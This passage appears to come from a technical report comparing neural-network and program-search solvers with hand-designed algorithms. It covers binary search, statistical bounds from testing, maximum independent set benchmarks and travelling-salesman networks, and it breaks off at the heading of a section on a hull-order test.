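# Learned solvers and hand-designed algorithms: performance, failures and interpretability

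## What is being compared, and how reliability is measured

A solver is a procedure that takes an instance of a problem and returns an answer, such as a short route for a given map or a forecast from a set of atmospheric measurements. For most of the history of computing, solvers were hand-designed algorithms, in which people chose every step. Two other kinds have since become common. A learned solver is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers called weights. Engineers train it by adjusting the weights over many examples until its answers are right. A searched program is the best of a great many candidate programs that a computer has generated and tested. Learned solvers and searched programs may work well before anyone can explain why, and sometimes no explanation is ever found.

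Anyone choosing between such solvers needs to know how well each performs, which inputs it fails on, what mechanism it uses, and whether someone who distrusts it can check its answers. "Mechanism" here means the steps the solver takes to reach an answer, described well enough to predict what it will do on new inputs.

### Finding a name in a sorted list

Binary search is the standard hand-designed algorithm for finding a name in an alphabetical list. It looks at the middle entry and discards the first half of the list if the name comes later in the alphabet, or the second half if it comes earlier. It repeats this on what remains until it finds the name or runs out of entries. For a list of a million names, this takes at most 20 looks.

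Binary search for a name in an alphabetical list can be proved correct. After each look, the name must lie in the part that remains if it is in the list at all, because the list is in order. The remaining part shrinks with each look, so the search must stop. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) describe such guarantees as a precondition (what the algorithm assumes about its input, here that the list is in order), a postcondition (what is then true of its output) and a statement of how time and memory grow with the size of the input. They point out that neural networks offer no such guarantees, even for sorting. Experiments can show that a network works on certain instances, including some larger than those it was trained on, but not that it works at every size or on every input of one size.

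Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Data Structures*, trained a learned solver made of two networks for nearly the same task, with numbers in place of names. The first network received 100 unsorted numbers and could rearrange them. The second received a query and had seven looks at the rearranged list to find the number nearest to it. The researchers supplied only the right answer to each training query, with no instruction to sort. After at most two million training steps, the first network put about 99.5% of the numbers in their correct sorted position, and the second searched the sorted list. In its early looks, the second network found the nearest number more often than binary search did, because it did not always begin in the middle. For a query near the top of the range, it started near the end of the list, much as a person looking for "Young" opens a phone book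 towards the back. On the last look it did worse than binary search, which the researchers think was probably because of the 0.5% of numbers out of place.

To produce a searched program for the task, a computer might assemble short programs from a handful of instructions. An evaluator, the program that scores candidates, runs each one on a set of test lists and gives higher scores for right answers and fewer looks. Random changes to the best candidates supply the next batch. Suppose the search ends with a program identical to binary search except for one line, which cuts the remaining part at 15/32 of its length instead of at the middle. Anyone can read that line, but nobody chose it, and it may reflect some regularity in the test lists or an accident of the search. The proof of correctness still holds, since it needs only a cut somewhere inside the remaining part, but the worst case for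 a million names rises from 20 looks to 23.

### What hand design does not guarantee

Even binary search, a favourable example of hand design, has been implemented incorrectly. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a fault in the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library. To find the middle of the remaining part of the list, the program added the positions of its two ends and halved the sum. The integers it used stop at 2^31 − 1, about 2.1 billion. In a list of roughly a billion entries or more, the sum can pass that limit and wrap round to a negative number, which crashes the program. The fault was in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault, in a program that Bentley had tested and proved correct. His proof assumed integers with no upper limit. Bloch's own repair for the C language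 relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out. If a fault can go unnoticed for so long in a program of seventeen lines, nobody should assume that a solver of a hundred thousand lines has none.

Many hand-designed solvers never had a proof. For problems too hard to solve exactly, people use heuristics, rules that tend to give good answers without any guarantee. Gupta and Roughgarden (2020), in *Data-Driven Algorithm Design*, write that for most hard problems the understanding of when different heuristics work well "remains primitive". One of their examples is the 2016–2017 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought back licences from television stations and resold the spectrum for wireless broadband, raising roughly $10 billion for the government. A greedy rule, which takes the best-looking choice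 at each step and never revises it, determined which stations stayed on the air. It favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. Many formulas combine value and interference, with no obvious reason to prefer one, and the designers justified theirs by trial and error on synthetic instances they thought representative. CPLEX, a widely used commercial optimisation program, has 135 parameters, and according to its manual, users "may need to experiment with them".

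Choosing a formula by its results on sample instances is similar to training. Gupta and Roughgarden analyse it as a statistical learning problem in which the sample instances serve as training data. It differs from training a neural network mainly in how many numbers are adjusted and whether a person can still read the result.

### Three senses of understanding

People say they understand a solver when they can read its code, know its mechanism, or have a proof about its answers on all inputs. Each of these is possible without the others.

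Readable code is the weakest of them. Any Java programmer could read the line that found the middle of the list, yet the fault remained. A program found by search may have hundreds of lines, each a simple addition or comparison, whose combined effect nobody can predict without running them.

The network of Salemohamed and colleagues is the opposite case. A reader can learn nothing from its weights, but the researchers recovered much of its mechanism by recording how it arranged the numbers and where it looked. They also trained it on lists of 15 numbers spread over several scales, so that a query gave no hint of its position in the list, and allowed it three looks. Its behaviour then resembled binary search. The researchers concede, however, that learned structures lack the provable guarantees of classical ones. Knowing that the network sorts and then searches also does not let anyone predict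 which half per cent of the numbers will end up out of place.

A network trained to imitate an algorithm may compute its answers in another way, so how it works still has to be investigated. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined a standard network trained on the intermediate steps of insertion sort, a simple method that builds up a sorted list one element at a time. They took 64 lists of 16 elements and read off the answer the network would have given if stopped after each step. Half of the lists were sorted after four steps and 52 were sorted after ten. Real insertion sort finished none of them before step 14, so the network was reaching the right answers by a different method. They then built a network that had to pass through a fixed set of discrete states at every step. It trained on lists of 16 and sorted lists of 64 and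 128 without error, but when they removed some extra supervision about the state of the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even at length 16.

A guarantee can also be proved for a model when nobody knows how it works. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed replacing a database index, which locates records by their key, with a model that predicts a key's position in the sorted data. To get a guarantee, one runs the model on every stored key and records its largest overshoot and undershoot. Every stored key then lies within those distances of its predicted position. This proof by exhaustion requires no knowledge of what the weights do. It covers only the keys stored at the time of the check, so new data requires a new check. Extending it to absent keys requires a model whose predictions never fall as the key rises.

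A learned solver's mechanism can also be proved correct if its designers restrict it enough. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) confined networks to a finite set of predefined states and trained them on an algorithm's transitions between those states. They report perfect test scores on several problems and a proof that the learned algorithms are correct on any test data.

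### Average case, worst case and distribution shift

Which of two solvers for a problem performs better usually depends on the input. Insertion sort, for example, is faster than merge sort on lists already in order but slower on many others. To compare solvers overall, one has to summarise their performance over many inputs in a single figure. Worst-case performance is performance on the least favourable input of a given size. Average-case performance is the mean over a stated distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs.

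*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, a review article, gives examples of how both figures can mislead. The simplex method, a 1940s procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely solves problems with millions of variables. But in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method has a better worst-case running time but is much slower in practice.

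Average-case figures fail in the opposite direction, by making an algorithm look more reliable than it is. Suppose each pair of people in a network are friends with probability one half, except for a hidden group who are all friends with one another. If the group is large enough, a trivial algorithm finds it almost every time by picking the people with the most friends. If someone then deletes friendships between members and outsiders until members have no more friends than anybody else, the group stands out more clearly, since it has fewer ties to outsiders. But the algorithm no longer finds it, because it relied on members having more friends, which was an accident of the original distribution.

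A difference between the inputs on which people train or design a solver and those it meets in use goes by the name of distribution shift. Binary search itself supplies a measured case. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) gives networks the task of imitating thirty textbook algorithms, binary search among them. The networks train on inputs of 16 elements and then face inputs of 64. Four of them scored as follows on binary search, where 100% means no errors:

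| Network | 16 elements | 64 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 95.72% | 23.50% |
| Message-passing network | 94.19% | 36.83% |
| Pointer graph network | 94.17% | 76.95% |
| Deep Sets | 93.34% | 47.97% |

At the training size, the four networks score within two and a half points of one another, and the one that scores best there scores worst at 64. The scores in the left-hand column therefore did not show which network would do best on longer lists. Later designs narrowed the gap. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Xu and Veličković, 2024) lists four networks that score between 65% and 86% on the longer lists. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a mean of 98.89% over three training runs, and 100% in one variant, compared with 94.47% for the best earlier model it lists. These are the developers' own figures. The algorithm that all these networks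 imitate makes no errors at either size.

### What a clean test record shows

When there is no proof that a program is correct, people test it, but tests are weaker evidence than a proof. In a programming quiz in Communications of the ACM, readers could show that each faulty program was wrong by finding one input on which it failed, but for the sixth version the author asked for an argument that it was correct.

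Tests that produce no failures still put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a solver fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the solver succeeds on all n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a thousand tests, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, all thousand tests would succeed less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

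Test sets are often far smaller than that. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* supplies 32 test inputs for many of its tasks, and a solver that handled all 32 perfectly could still fail on about 9% of such inputs. Claims of generalisation are therefore limited by the tests behind them. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) describes learned programs for sorting and for searching ordered lists that were more efficient than comparable hand-coded ones and generalised "to any tested input complexity". That claim covers only the input complexities that were tested.

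The rule also assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the solver. If someone did, a valid bound on its failure rate requires new tests. For example, if a search produces 1,000 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 1%, about 49 of them will pass all 300 tests by luck. Applying the rule to one of those 49 using the same tests would lead to the wrong conclusion that its failure rate is probably below 1%.

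When the inputs change, the bound no longer applies. Suppose a solver fails on all lists that contain a repeated name and no others, and one test list in a thousand contains a repeated name. A run of 1,000 tests will miss the fault 37% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%. But in an office where one list in five contains a repeated name, the same solver fails 20% of the time. In general, if no input turns up more than c times as often in use as in testing, the failure rate can grow at most c-fold. There is no such c for inputs that could never have turned up in testing. The overflow in binary search was a fault of this sort. Bloch writes that lists of a billion entries were "inconceivable" in the 1980s, but by 2006 they were common at Google.

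A low failure rate gives little protection against adversarial inputs, which somebody chooses in order to make the solver fail. If the solver fails on 0.3% of inputs, random guessing finds a failing input after about 333 attempts on average, and the opponent can then submit it every time. Hand-designed algorithms are also vulnerable. A computer's cache is a small, fast memory, and when it is full, a fixed policy decides which page of data to evict. An opponent can make any deterministic policy miss on every request by repeatedly requesting the page it has just evicted. On the same sequence, a policy that knew the future would miss at most once in k requests, where k is the number of pages the cache holds. The usual policy, which evicts the page unused for longest, does well in practice because real programs tend to request the same pages again soon. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* cites a theorem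 that bounds this policy's misses according to how strong that tendency is.

### Checking an answer without trusting the solver

A proof about all inputs and a check on each answer both hold even when an opponent chooses the inputs, but the check is usually easier to obtain for a solver whose mechanism nobody knows. A certificate is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer without trusting the solver. In the list of names, the certificate can be a position: the solver reports that "Okafor" is entry 612,044, and the checker looks at that entry. If the name is missing, the solver can give the two neighbouring entries it would fall between, which proves its absence if the list is known to be in order. The checker reads only one or two entries and doesn't depend on how the solver works. It can't correct a wrong answer, but it can reject it and leave the task to a slower method.

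In the learned index built by Kraska and colleagues, a model predicts a key's position in sorted data, and a local search runs from there until it finds the key. A poor prediction therefore slows the search but never produces a wrong answer. Computer scientists study many other algorithms that use predictions this way. That left only speed to test, and the first version was very slow. On 200 million web-server records, a small network took about 80,000 nanoseconds to make one prediction, compared with roughly 300 for a B-tree, the standard hand-designed index, and 900 for binary search over the whole list. With lighter code and a hierarchy of small models instead of one network, the learned index ran up to 70% faster than B-trees. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned indexes with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets and confirmed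 that learned indexes can be faster when the data sits in memory and does not change.

Answers to other problems are harder to check. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed tour through a hundred cities, but the sum does not show that no shorter tour exists. A solver that declares a set of logical constraints impossible to satisfy has to supply a proof, which may be very long. The only way to check a weather forecast is to wait and compare it with the weather.

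## Maximum independent set: trained networks against a greedy rule and a classical solver

A graph is a collection of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such group. For example, if the nodes are exams and an edge joins any two exams that share a student, an independent set is a group of exams that can take place at the same time. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the graph, and most computer scientists believe none exists. People therefore use heuristics, and since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to find large independent sets.

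### A greedy rule on seven nodes

The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The degree-based greedy rule adds the node with the smallest degree to the independent set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes are left. A node with few neighbours seems a good choice because it rules out few others.

In a graph with nodes A to G, A shares edges with B, C and D. Each of those three also shares an edge with E, F and G, which all share edges with one another. A has the lowest degree, 3, compared with 4 for B, C and D and 5 for E, F and G. The greedy rule therefore takes A and deletes B, C and D. It can then take only one of E, F and G, so it ends with two nodes, although B, C and D form an independent set of three.

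B, C and D share no edges, which is easy to check. Proving that no larger independent set exists takes more work, but this graph has a short proof. Its seven nodes divide into three cliques, {A, B}, {C, E, F} and {D, G}, which are groups where every node shares an edge with every other. An independent set can contain at most one node from each clique, so it can have at most three nodes here. For many graphs, this method gives an upper bound larger than the true maximum. A ring of five nodes takes three cliques to cover, but its largest independent set has two nodes. For large random graphs the true maximum is usually unknown, so researchers compare solvers with one another instead.

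### How KaMIS combines greedy choice, local search and reductions

KaMIS (Karlsruhe Maximum Independent Sets) is the hand-designed solver that most researchers use for comparison. It alternates between greedy choice, local search and graph reductions.

Local search starts from an independent set and tries to improve it by small exchanges. KaMIS removes one node and looks for two that can replace it. In a chain of three nodes, for example, it can replace the middle node with the two ends. This exchange doesn't help on the seven-node graph if the search starts from A and E. Removing A frees no new node because E still blocks B, C and D, and removing E makes room for only one node of the triangle. The search would have to remove A and E together to reach B, C and D.

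Reductions shrink the graph without losing the best answer. If a node has exactly one neighbour, any maximum independent set must contain one of the two, because otherwise the node could be added. If the set contains the neighbour, swapping it for the node keeps the size the same. The solver can therefore add the node to its solution, delete both from the graph and continue on the smaller graph, where further reductions may have become possible. *Accelerating Local Search for the Maximum Independent Set Problem* (2016) cites work that used more advanced reductions to find exact solutions for social networks of up to 3.2 million nodes in less than a second.

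KaMIS comes in two versions, ReduMIS and OnlineMIS. ReduMIS, from *Finding Near-Optimal Independent Sets at Scale* (2015), applies many reductions and then runs an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of independent sets and combines them into new ones. On nine graphs of roughly 11,000 to 16,000 nodes whose maximum was known, ReduMIS found the maximum in every run. Its preprocessing is slow on huge graphs, so OnlineMIS uses only a simple reduction to run faster. Each reduction is proven correct, but KaMIS as a whole is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee a maximum set.

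### How the trained networks build a set

LwD ("Learning what to Defer", 2020) builds a set in steps. At each step its network adds no node, one node or several, and it never removes any. Its developers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which lets a network try things out and adjusts its weights based on rewards for good results. LTFT ("Let the Flows Tell", 2023) also never removes a node, but it adds exactly one per step. Its network is a GFlowNet, a model that learns to build objects piece by piece and to produce better ones more often. LTFT therefore follows the same procedure as the greedy rule, except that a network picks the next node.

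DIFUSCO (2023) and DiffUCO (2024) are diffusion models that generate all the vertices in the set together. They start from random noise and refine it over repeated passes until it describes a solution. DIFUSCO trains on graphs paired with solutions, which must come from an existing solver, while DiffUCO trains on graphs alone.

### Early warnings and a dispute over baselines

In 2022 Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber published a solver based on a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its state using information from its neighbours. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) found that this solver did not beat the degree-based greedy rule on random regular graphs, where every node has the same degree.

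Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected that the critique tested only sparse graphs, where greedy rules are expected to do well. They pointed to their own graph colouring results, in which networks showed potential to outperform greedy rules on dense instances, and argued that networks might scale better. The critique also tested only one network, despite its broad title.

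Also in 2022, Böther and colleagues examined tree search guided by a neural network. A tree search tries including a node, explores what follows, then goes back and tries excluding it. The network suggested which branch to explore first. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) reports that the study found these suggestions no better than those of traditional heuristics. Böther and colleagues also retested a claim by LwD's developers that LwD outperformed KaMIS on very large, very sparse random graphs, and found the two about equal.

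Theory also gives reason for doubt. On random regular graphs, an algorithm that decides about each node using only the nearby part of the graph can find sets of at most about half the maximum size. A graph neural network with a fixed number of message rounds is such an algorithm. Wu and colleagues note that the proof covers only solvers that rely entirely on the network, and it may not apply to more complicated ones.

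### The benchmark of Wu, Zhao and Arora

Wu and colleagues tested whether the newer networks had overcome these problems, using four kinds of graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges between random pairs of nodes. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node attaches to m existing ones and is more likely to attach to those that already have many edges. RB graphs come from a random constraint problem and are considered hard. The fourth kind came from two collections of real networks, REDDIT-MULTI-5K and COLLAB.

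For nearly every combination of size and density, each network trained on 4,000 graphs of the same type as the test graphs, so distribution shift can't explain poor results there. Each network was then tested on eight new random graphs, or on 100 graphs from each real collection. The greedy rule and KaMIS ran on a single CPU thread with a limit of 24 hours, though ReduMIS never took more than about 75 minutes on graphs of up to 3,000 nodes. The networks ran on A100 GPUs (four for DiffUCO) with a limit of 96 hours, including training. The networks and the greedy rule each had 20 attempts per graph, and the best attempt counted.

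The average set sizes on some of the Erdős–Rényi graphs were as follows. An asterisk marks a network whose training ran out of time, and a dagger marks one trained on graphs with different settings.

| Nodes | Average degree | Greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29.25 | 30.50 | 30.38 | 28.62 | 30.25 | 30.02 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 | 311.67 |
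| 1,000 | 100 | 60.63 | 66.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 | 63.55† |
| 3,000 | 10 | 907.13 | 954.25 | 934.12 | 888.25 | 902.00 | 935.28† |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.63 | 201.50 | 190.75* | 184.00 | 171.38 | 194.07† |

In the last row, ReduMIS found sets nearly 10% larger than the greedy rule's. LTFT's sets were 0.2% larger than the greedy rule's, and DIFUSCO's were 7% smaller, even though DIFUSCO was trained on ReduMIS's solutions. LwD, the oldest of the four networks, performed best among them overall.

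The networks came close to ReduMIS on small or sparse graphs. LwD was within half a per cent of it at 100 nodes and average degree 10, and DIFUSCO nearly tied with it on sparse Barabási–Albert graphs of 1,000 nodes (417.12 against 417.13). On the Reddit graphs, LwD, DIFUSCO, DiffUCO and the greedy rule all found independent sets averaging about 350.7 nodes, so these graphs were too easy to show any benefit from training. On the larger RB graphs, ReduMIS averaged 42.95 nodes and the greedy rule 39.16. All four networks did worse than the greedy rule, with averages ranging from 38.91 for DiffUCO down to 32.55 for LwD.

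The four networks fell further behind ReduMIS as the random graphs became larger or denser. This is evidence against the hope that networks would outperform classical solvers on dense instances, at least for independent sets and these four networks. None of them could complete training on graphs of more than 3,000 nodes within the limits, whereas ReduMIS handled graphs with a million nodes.

Wu and colleagues report that most papers on such methods leave out the degree-based greedy rule. LTFT beats this simple rule by only about a third of a node, after hours of training on a graphics processor. A comparison that omits the rule makes LTFT's 184.00 look like a clear success next to DIFUSCO's 171.38, so researchers can use a weak baseline to claim progress even when every number they report is correct.

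Two methods in the benchmark use graphics processors but do not learn from training graphs. One of them, iSCO, makes many random changes to a set and favours those that improve it. It scored 200.38 in the last row of the table, within 1% of ReduMIS and well ahead of every network. Much of the benefit of a graphics processor can therefore come from faster search.

ReduMIS finds larger independent sets than theory would have predicted. For very large random graphs with n nodes and average degree d, the maximum independent set has about 2n ln d / d nodes. Taking nodes at random gives about half as many, n ln d / d, and theorists have conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better by a constant factor. With 3,000 nodes and average degree 100, n ln d / d is about 138, and ReduMIS found 201.50. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns graphs growing without limit. A related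 proof assumes an average degree above e^20, or about 485 million, so the theory hardly applies to graphs of practical size.

### Comparing a network's choices with the greedy rule's

To find out why some networks performed so much like the greedy rule, Wu and colleagues compared their choices with the rule's. LTFT adds one node at a time, so they checked at each step whether the node it added had the smallest degree among those remaining. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with average degree 30 or more, it did so in over 85% of steps in all but one setting. On large and fairly dense Barabási–Albert graphs, the figure was over 75%. Where LTFT departed from the greedy choice more often, it did worse than the greedy rule.

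ReduMIS and the diffusion models don't add nodes in a fixed order, so Wu and colleagues devised a procedure they call serialization, which turns any finished set into a sequence of choices. It takes the node in the set with the smallest degree, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes in the set remain. It then counts how often the node taken also had the smallest degree in the whole remaining graph. Serialization breaks ties at random, so they ran it 100 times for each set and kept the run that agreed most with the greedy rule.

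On the seven-node graph, the best set is {B, C, D}, and its serialization might start with B. This first choice disagrees with the greedy rule, which would have chosen A because it has a smaller degree. Choosing B removes it and its neighbors A, E, F and G from the graph. C and D then have no edges, so both remaining choices agree with the greedy rule.

On random graphs, sets from ReduMIS, OnlineMIS, iSCO and LwD often departed from the greedy choice in the first third of the sequence, agreed with it much more in the middle third, and agreed almost completely at the end. The greedy rule thus seems to go wrong mainly in its early choices, when it has no way yet to identify the ones that will matter. DIFUSCO's sets agreed with the greedy rule less often throughout, which suggests that DIFUSCO misses easy gains at the end. The effect of adding local search afterwards supports this. On graphs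 with 3,000 nodes and average degree 30, local search added 29 nodes to DIFUSCO's sets but only four to the greedy rule's. Even so, DIFUSCO's improved average of 442.75 was lower than the greedy rule's 451.88 without local search.

For the one-shot solvers, the sequence is a reconstruction, not the order in which they made their choices. LwD's actual steps are known, so Wu and colleagues could check the method against them. Agreement also rose from the first third of those steps to the last, though at lower percentages.

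Wu and colleagues write that LTFT ends up "reasoning similarly" to the greedy rule, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that it usually makes the same kind of choice. Some agreement is automatic, because any solver agrees with the greedy rule once only isolated nodes remain. Agreement of 85% also leaves about 28 choices unexplained in a set of 184 nodes, and nobody has traced how the weights produce any of them.

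Some Barabási–Albert graphs in the same benchmark are a harder test. The m starting nodes share no edges, so they form a very large independent set when m is large compared with the size of the graph. The greedy rule tends to miss this set because the oldest nodes collect the most edges. With 1,000 nodes and m = 150, ReduMIS, LwD and iSCO all found the set of 150, while the greedy rule averaged 81.50 and LTFT 82.25. With 3,000 nodes and m = 500, the greedy rule averaged 141.00 and LTFT 223.88, still far below the 500 available. LTFT failed like the greedy rule on the smaller graphs but beat it by more than 80 nodes on the larger ones, so its mechanism is only partly known.

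### FrontierCO: eight problems and language-model agents

Random graphs might be an unfair test if real problems have structure that networks can exploit. For *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected instances of eight optimisation problems from competitions and public archives. The problems include maximum independent set, routing, scheduling, placing facilities and connecting points by the tree of least total weight. Each problem has an easy set, which good classical solvers now handle, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. They ran 16 machine-learning solvers and the leading classical solver for each problem, with an hour per instance.

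They also included three systems in which a language model writes a solver as a program, tests it and revises it; the report returns to such systems in the section on programs evolved against a score. The results for independent sets, as average gaps to the best known solution, were:

| Solver | Type | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | hand-designed | 1.51% | 2.65% |
| RLNN | neural network | 6.29% | 6.31% |
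| DiffUCO | neural network | 9.54% | 6.45% |
| SDDS | neural network | 11.85% | 5.24% |
| Self-Refine | program written by a language model | 1.30% | 4.02% |
| ReEvo | program written by a language model | 1.44% | 4.81% |
| FunSearch | program written by a language model | 1.87% | 4.97% |

DiffUCO and its successor SDDS did better on the hard set than on the easy one, probably because the hard graphs, though difficult for KaMIS, come from the same RB model as the networks' training graphs.

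Across the eight problems and both levels of difficulty, a classical solver had the smallest average gap in 14 of 16 cases. The networks DiffUCO and SDDS ran out of memory on the hard instances of the dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest group of nodes that has every other node as a neighbour. On the hard facility-location instances, all three networks had an average gap of 55%, compared with 0.01% for the commercial solver Gurobi.

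Feng and colleagues conclude that "neural solvers excel on structured problems", but their results support a weaker claim. The strongest evidence comes from job-shop scheduling, which assigns the steps of many jobs to machines. On hard instances, two neural solvers came within 1.0% and 1.5% of the best known schedules in about a minute, whereas the commercial solver CPLEX came within 0.01% but used the full hour. Geometry also helped one network, which learned to predict the extra junction points of a shortest connecting tree when the points lay in a plane, but made no progress on graphs without such a layout. Adding a network also improved a weaker solver, the open-source SCIP, cutting its gap on easy facility-location instances from 6.50% to 3.22%, though Gurobi had no gap.

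Classical solvers lost in two cases, both to language-model programs. Self-Refine beat KaMIS by 0.21 percentage points on the easy independent-set instances, and FunSearch narrowly beat the leading solver on hard delivery-routing instances (6.52% against 6.74%). Neither win is decisive. Self-Refine's gap had a standard deviation of 3.89 points across instances, and Self-Refine used the whole hour, while KaMIS typically took under four minutes.

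Feng and colleagues also credit these systems with discovering new strategies on hard instances, yet they write elsewhere that every algorithm in the programs can be mapped to an existing one. Self-Refine's program for independent sets reduces the graph, solves small remainders exactly, and runs local search with a pool of solutions that it recombines. KaMIS uses largely the same techniques, and FunSearch's routing program is likewise a new combination of published ones. Feng and colleagues could identify the existing algorithms because the programs, unlike a network's weights, can be read.

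### Results from 2026

A learned solver has beaten KaMIS on a standard benchmark, though it probably needed much more time per graph. Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, applied a small network repeatedly to the same graph and ran many noisy copies in parallel. On 128 random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes, KaMIS finds independent sets averaging 44.87 nodes in 24 seconds per graph. With ten copies, the learned solver averaged 44.37 nodes in 18.7 seconds. It passed KaMIS with 200 copies, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, so this would take about six minutes per graph if the network were applied the same number of times.

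Three sampling methods that involve no learning also beat KaMIS on these graphs, with averages of 45.05 to 45.24, and the fastest took 0.65 seconds on a graphics processor. A diffusion model combined with the fastest sampler had the highest average in the comparison, 45.27. The sampler alone averaged 45.05 and the diffusion model alone 42.56, so the sampler contributed most of the combined method's performance. Zhang and Swoboda observe that long search helps more than learning on these graphs.

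The 24-second KaMIS result is also a weaker baseline than the one Wu and colleagues used, which could run for up to 24 hours. The new network was trained on labels from KaMIS runs of only ten seconds, and it later improved on 16% of those labels. A learned solver can now beat a short KaMIS run on one well-studied type of graph, but it has not been tested against a long run.

Other work uses learning for part of the task. *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (2026) describes networks that shrink the graph before another procedure solves it, and reports shorter running times with near-optimal sets. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues trained a language model to write reusable solvers for a more general selection problem. The model's programs beat a local search but not the classical solver CP-SAT.

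Hand-designed solvers also fail on some graphs, as Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) showed in *SailSearch* by building graphs to defeat them. They began with a system of equations, each specifying whether the sum of three binary variables is even or odd. Four combinations of values satisfy each equation, and each combination became a node. The four nodes for one equation form a clique, and further edges join nodes from different equations that give a shared variable different values. An independent set with one node from every clique corresponds to a solution of the whole system. Verma and colleagues had chosen a solution in advance, so they knew that such a set existed. They also knew that it was the maximum, because an independent set can contain at most one node from each clique.

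Verma and colleagues did not test trained networks, but they ran 13 configurations of existing solvers, including ReduMIS and OnlineMIS, on nine such graphs with 960 to 3,996 nodes. None of the 154 eight-hour runs reached the maximum. On the seven largest graphs, the best sets were 5 to 15 nodes short, or less than 2%. Local search has little to guide it here, because an assignment that breaks only two equations can still differ from the solution in at least 86 variables on the smallest graph and 404 on the largest. They also wrote a program that recognises the hidden equations and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. It found the maximum on each graph in under 0.08 seconds.

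## Travelling salesman networks and the habits they learned

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. A map of n cities has (n − 1)!/2 tours, which is 12 for five cities and 181,440 for ten, so nobody can compare them all on a large map. Like the independent set problem, it is NP-hard. Hand-designed solvers still handle it very well, and researchers have trained many neural networks to solve it. In the past two years, a few researchers have looked inside those networks to find out how they choose a tour.

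### Concorde and LKH

Concorde is an exact solver, so its answer comes with a proof that no shorter tour exists. Such a proof is short for four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Every tour has four edges, each at least 1 long, so no tour can be shorter than 4. The tour around the sides has length 4, so it is optimal.

On larger maps, Concorde computes such a lower bound by solving an easier problem, in which a tour may use fractions of edges as long as the fractions at each city add up to two. It then adds constraints that every real tour satisfies but the fractional answer breaks, which raises the bound. When more constraints stop helping, it splits the problem into one case that includes a certain edge and one that excludes it. It finishes when the lower bound reaches the length of the best tour found. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*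 (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025), Concorde can prove a tour is the shortest on maps of up to tens of thousands of cities, although its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

LKH, a heuristic named after Lin, Kernighan and Helsgaun, starts from a complete tour, removes a few edges, and reconnects the pieces differently if that shortens the tour. It usually finds excellent tours, even on very large maps, but it cannot prove that they are optimal.

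### How AM, POMO and LEHD build a tour

AM (the Attention Model), POMO and LEHD, three well-known networks for this problem, build a tour one city at a time. An encoder turns the coordinates of each city into a list of numbers called an embedding. A decoder uses the embeddings to score every unvisited city, and the solver moves to the city with the highest score. It never revises a choice, and after the last city it returns to the start.

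AM and POMO have most of their layers in the encoder, which runs once, before the tour begins, and only one layer in the decoder. LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder") has one encoder layer and six decoder layers. At every step, it reruns all six decoder layers on the start city, the current city and the unvisited cities, so it does much more computation that depends on how far the tour has got. AM and POMO were trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for shorter tours, while LEHD was trained on solved examples.

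People normally run POMO from many starting cities, on eight rotated or mirrored copies of the map, and keep the shortest tour. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, switched off such aids and studied the single tour each network builds.

### The hull-order test

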